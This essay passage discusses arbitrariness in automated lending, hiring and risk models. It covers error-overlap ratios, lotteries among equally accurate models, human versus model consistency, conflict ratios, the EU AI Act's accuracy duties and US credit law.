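*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes measuring this problem by dividing the observed share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the decision-makers' errors were unrelated. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of good applicants and their errors are unrelated, all three would refuse 0.8% of good applicants. If they use the same model, they would all refuse the same 20%, so the ratio would be 25.

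The ratio is meant to measure the overlap in errors separately from accuracy, so it is a poor guide to total harm. If the shared model improves until it refuses only 5% of good applicants, the share of people shut out falls by three-quarters, but the ratio rises from 25 to 400. A regulator should look at both the ratio and the share of people shut out.

Lenders' decisions can become uniform even when they don't buy the same model. Creel and Hellman note that companies with different models often train them on the same data, because good data are expensive. Medical deep-learning studies, for example, have drawn most of their US patients from California, Massachusetts and New York. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on equally accurate models, also notes that outcomes can become uniform when systems share only some of their components.

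This evidence shows that the conditions for repeated exclusion exist, but not how many people it affects. Some older evidence points against repeated exclusion. Creel and Hellman cite a finding from 2014 or earlier that 29% of consumers had credit scores at least 50 points apart at the three main US credit bureaus. The writers they cite took this as a sign of arbitrary scoring, but it also meant that someone with a bad score at one bureau might do better with a lender that used another.

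Whether an institution should prefer consistency or variety depends on the decision, according to Gur-Arieh and Lee (2025), as summarized by Ganesh and colleagues. Variety is better when the decision involves value judgments or many institutions make it, because it prevents blanket rejections. If the question is factual or only one institution decides, people need to trust the answer, so consistency is better. This rule works well for a prison service, which is the only one an inmate can deal with. It is less clear for lending, where repayment is a matter of fact but many lenders decide. Ganesh and colleagues favor variety for loans. That seems right for differences between lenders, but a single lender should still try to give an applicant the same answer in March and September.

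### Choosing a fairer model

Having many equally accurate models can also be an advantage. Black, Raghavan and Barocas saw it as a chance to choose a model for other qualities, such as fairness or simplicity, without losing accuracy. Later legal work, cited by Frohnapfel and colleagues, suggests that firms should search for models that discriminate less. One reason to do so comes from research cited by Singh and Castillo, which shows that a model picked at random from equally accurate ones may discriminate much more than the best of them.

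The search doesn't remove arbitrariness, though. Many of the COMPAS models that Marx and colleagues examined were nearly equal in both fairness and accuracy, so decisions about some people would still depend on which model was chosen.

Adjusting a model to treat groups more equally can make individual decisions less stable. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) argues that such adjustments can increase disagreement between models that differ only in the randomness of their training. This isn't inevitable, since the Catalan prison models had small gaps between groups and still mostly agreed. A developer should measure stability again after making a model fairer.

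Singh and Castillo's lowest-risk rule resolves the remaining conflicts in the person's favor, but a lender that approved everyone whom any model approves could make many more bad loans.

### Drawing lots

Creel and Hellman recommend randomness for hiring and lending. An employer would keep a set of good models and draw one at random for each decision. Their example has 1,000 applicants, ten of them well qualified. One model picks all ten except Juan, and another picks all ten except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If employers choose between the two models at random, both candidates get some interviews, and each employer still makes one error in 1,000.

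Choosing at random between models helps only with errors that the models don't share. The Catalan models made largely the same errors, so most wrongly flagged inmates would still be flagged. Random choice also couldn't help applicant E, whom both of the lender's models decline.

Making a new random draw for every application would also favor persistent applicants over those who accept the first refusal. If A has a 50% chance of approval each time she applies, she has an 87.5% chance of at least one approval in three attempts. The lender could avoid this by making one draw per applicant and keeping the result until her circumstances change. If other lenders do the same with their own draws, each gives her consistent answers, and a refusal from one doesn't mean a refusal from all.

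A lottery can also replace fine distinctions that aren't worth making. Bambauer and colleagues suggest that an institution could use a few important factors to sort people into broad groups, then treat everyone within a group alike, either by giving them all the same thing or by holding a lottery. The US already awards some immigrant visas this way. The lender would approve the clearly strong applicants and draw lots among those whose scores are too close to separate reliably. A and B would then have the same chance of approval, which neither of the lender's models gives them.

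*Systemizing Multiplicity* reports that end users have a strong aversion to any deliberate randomness in automated decisions. Singh and Castillo cite a 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues as finding that stakeholders often view randomization unfavorably, and they give this as one reason for proposing a different rule.

Such attitudes matter in practice because people who think a procedure is unfair may stop applying or refuse to accept its results. But these attitudes don't show that the procedure is unfair, and people who object to lotteries don't necessarily support relying on a single model. When a lender trains one model and uses it for everyone, the random seed used in training determines the outcome in some close cases. People who dislike lotteries may dislike this just as much once they know about it.

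### Comparing models with people

Defenders of automated decisions often point out that people are inconsistent too. Two loan officers can disagree about the same file, and one officer may be stricter on a busy afternoon. If a model reduces this inconsistency and makes fewer errors, going back to loan officers because the model is unstable would harm applicants. Bambauer and colleagues similarly argue that withdrawing from automated decisions brings unfairness of its own.

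*(De)Noise* (2024) tested ways to make human decision-makers more consistent with one another. Every method that significantly improved both accuracy and consistency relied on an algorithm, either openly or behind the scenes. It found no method that worked where no data were available. These results are a fair argument for giving people algorithmic advice, and they make deferring to a human a weaker remedy than it sounds. If an ensemble declines to classify a patient and refers her to a doctor, the answer she gets may still depend on which doctor she sees.

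A model that replaces people should be at least as consistent as they are. Even if it is already more consistent, human inconsistency doesn't excuse a developer from making it more stable when that takes little effort. Consistency is also much easier to test in a model. The lender can run 101 versions of its model on A's file overnight, but it can't show the file to 101 loan officers who have never discussed such cases.

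The two kinds of inconsistency also affect the person refused differently. Creel and Hellman imagine a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. Her rule is arbitrary, but a candidate it excludes loses only one job, because other managers have different arbitrary rules. If one model replaces 1,000 managers, its arbitrary rule can exclude the same candidate from all 1,000 jobs. Advice from an algorithm could have a similar effect even when people make the final decision. Loan officers who all see the same score may agree more often partly because they now make the same mistakes.

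Experiments can measure how far officers follow an arbitrary score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that research on multiplicity has largely lacked such evidence. A lender could adapt that paper's college admissions experiment, which randomly assigned each reviewer to see scores from one of two equally accurate models. If A is approved just as often with either score, the officers' judgment is protecting her from the model's instability.

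### The EU's accuracy rules

The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education and access to essential services. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This means that the level of accuracy and robustness must be consistent, rather than the individual decisions. The lender's earlier update, for example, slightly raised accuracy but changed 9% of decisions.

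The Act also requires high-risk systems to deal with feedback loops. Singh and Castillo give the example of a model trained on rearrests. If the police arrest some groups more often, the model learns to rate them as riskier, and its ratings can reinforce the pattern. The duty covers a cause of bad decisions over time, but it doesn't require two versions of a model to give the same person the same decision.

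These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law entered into force that July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Technical standards that will specify how to measure accuracy are also late. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law.

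Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act already requires developers to report more than a system's average accuracy. Developers must document how accurate the system is for the "specific persons" on whom they intend it to be used, and must give similar information to the organizations that use it. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose meeting this duty with a **conflict ratio**, the share of equally accurate models that disagree with the majority about a person. If 101 models split 70 to 31 on A, her conflict ratio is about 0.31, out of a maximum of 0.5. *δ-ambiguity* is the share of people in a dataset whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen level δ. When δ is zero, it equals ordinary ambiguity.

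A developer could calculate these figures with a reasonable amount of computation. On a version of the COMPAS data, 500 decision trees gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, compared with 52% for the more than two million trees found by an exhaustive search. The method of generating the models mattered more than their number. In an artificial dataset where a coin flip decided the correct answer for half the cases, 10,000 models trained on identical data missed much of the conflict, while 200 models trained on resampled data came close to the right result. A developer that varies only the random seed and settings could therefore report too little conflict.

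The legal argument is weaker than the technical one. The Act's wording covers specific persons *or groups of persons*, so a developer could plausibly comply by reporting accuracy only for groups, such as women or people over 60. The duty to inform users applies only "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act doesn't specify which individuals to assess. They also acknowledge that it doesn't require organizations using a system to send high-conflict cases to a person, as they advise.

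Like self-consistency, the conflict ratio measures agreement, not correctness, so it would be zero for E. It also depends on the tolerance. In the main experiment, on employment data, the best model was 77.6% accurate, and any model within ten percentage points of it counted as comparable. Some of the reported conflict may therefore come from models that a sensible developer would have rejected. A regulator using the measure would have to fix the tolerance, or developers could lower their figures by choosing a narrow one.

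### US rules and the remaining gap

US credit law focuses on giving applicants reasons. Bambauer and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation require a lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to disclose the key factors behind a poor score. These rules help applicants correct mistakes in their files and detect forbidden reasons such as race.

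They do little for A. When the retrained model declines her, the lender can truthfully tell her that her time in the job was too short. The lender doesn't have to mention in the letter that the previous model accepted the same tenure, or that an equally accurate model would approve her today. She might stay in the job for another year and then find that the next model gives more weight to income.

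Regulators have sometimes used other rules to address unstable treatment. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission accused the credit card company CompuCredit of failing to properly disclose that it cut customers' credit limits after they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and billiard halls. Bambauer and colleagues think the case reflected unease that such a small act could have such a large effect. However, because the charge concerned disclosure, clearer fine print might have been enough to avoid it.

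Discrimination law protects people from unequal treatment based on characteristics such as race or sex. If an unstable model harms a protected group more than others, its owner may have to show a business need for it. Creel and Hellman think an owner could not show this for an arbitrary model. B has no discrimination claim if she differs from A only by 0.02 on a tenure index. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), which examines hiring under Canadian antidiscrimination law, says that legal scholars had written little about arbitrariness caused by equally accurate models.

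Medical devices come closest to having a rule about updates, because the Food and Drug Administration can agree to model changes in advance. In such an agreement, a manufacturer could promise to limit how many patients go from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after an update, but the agency's guidance doesn't set a limit.
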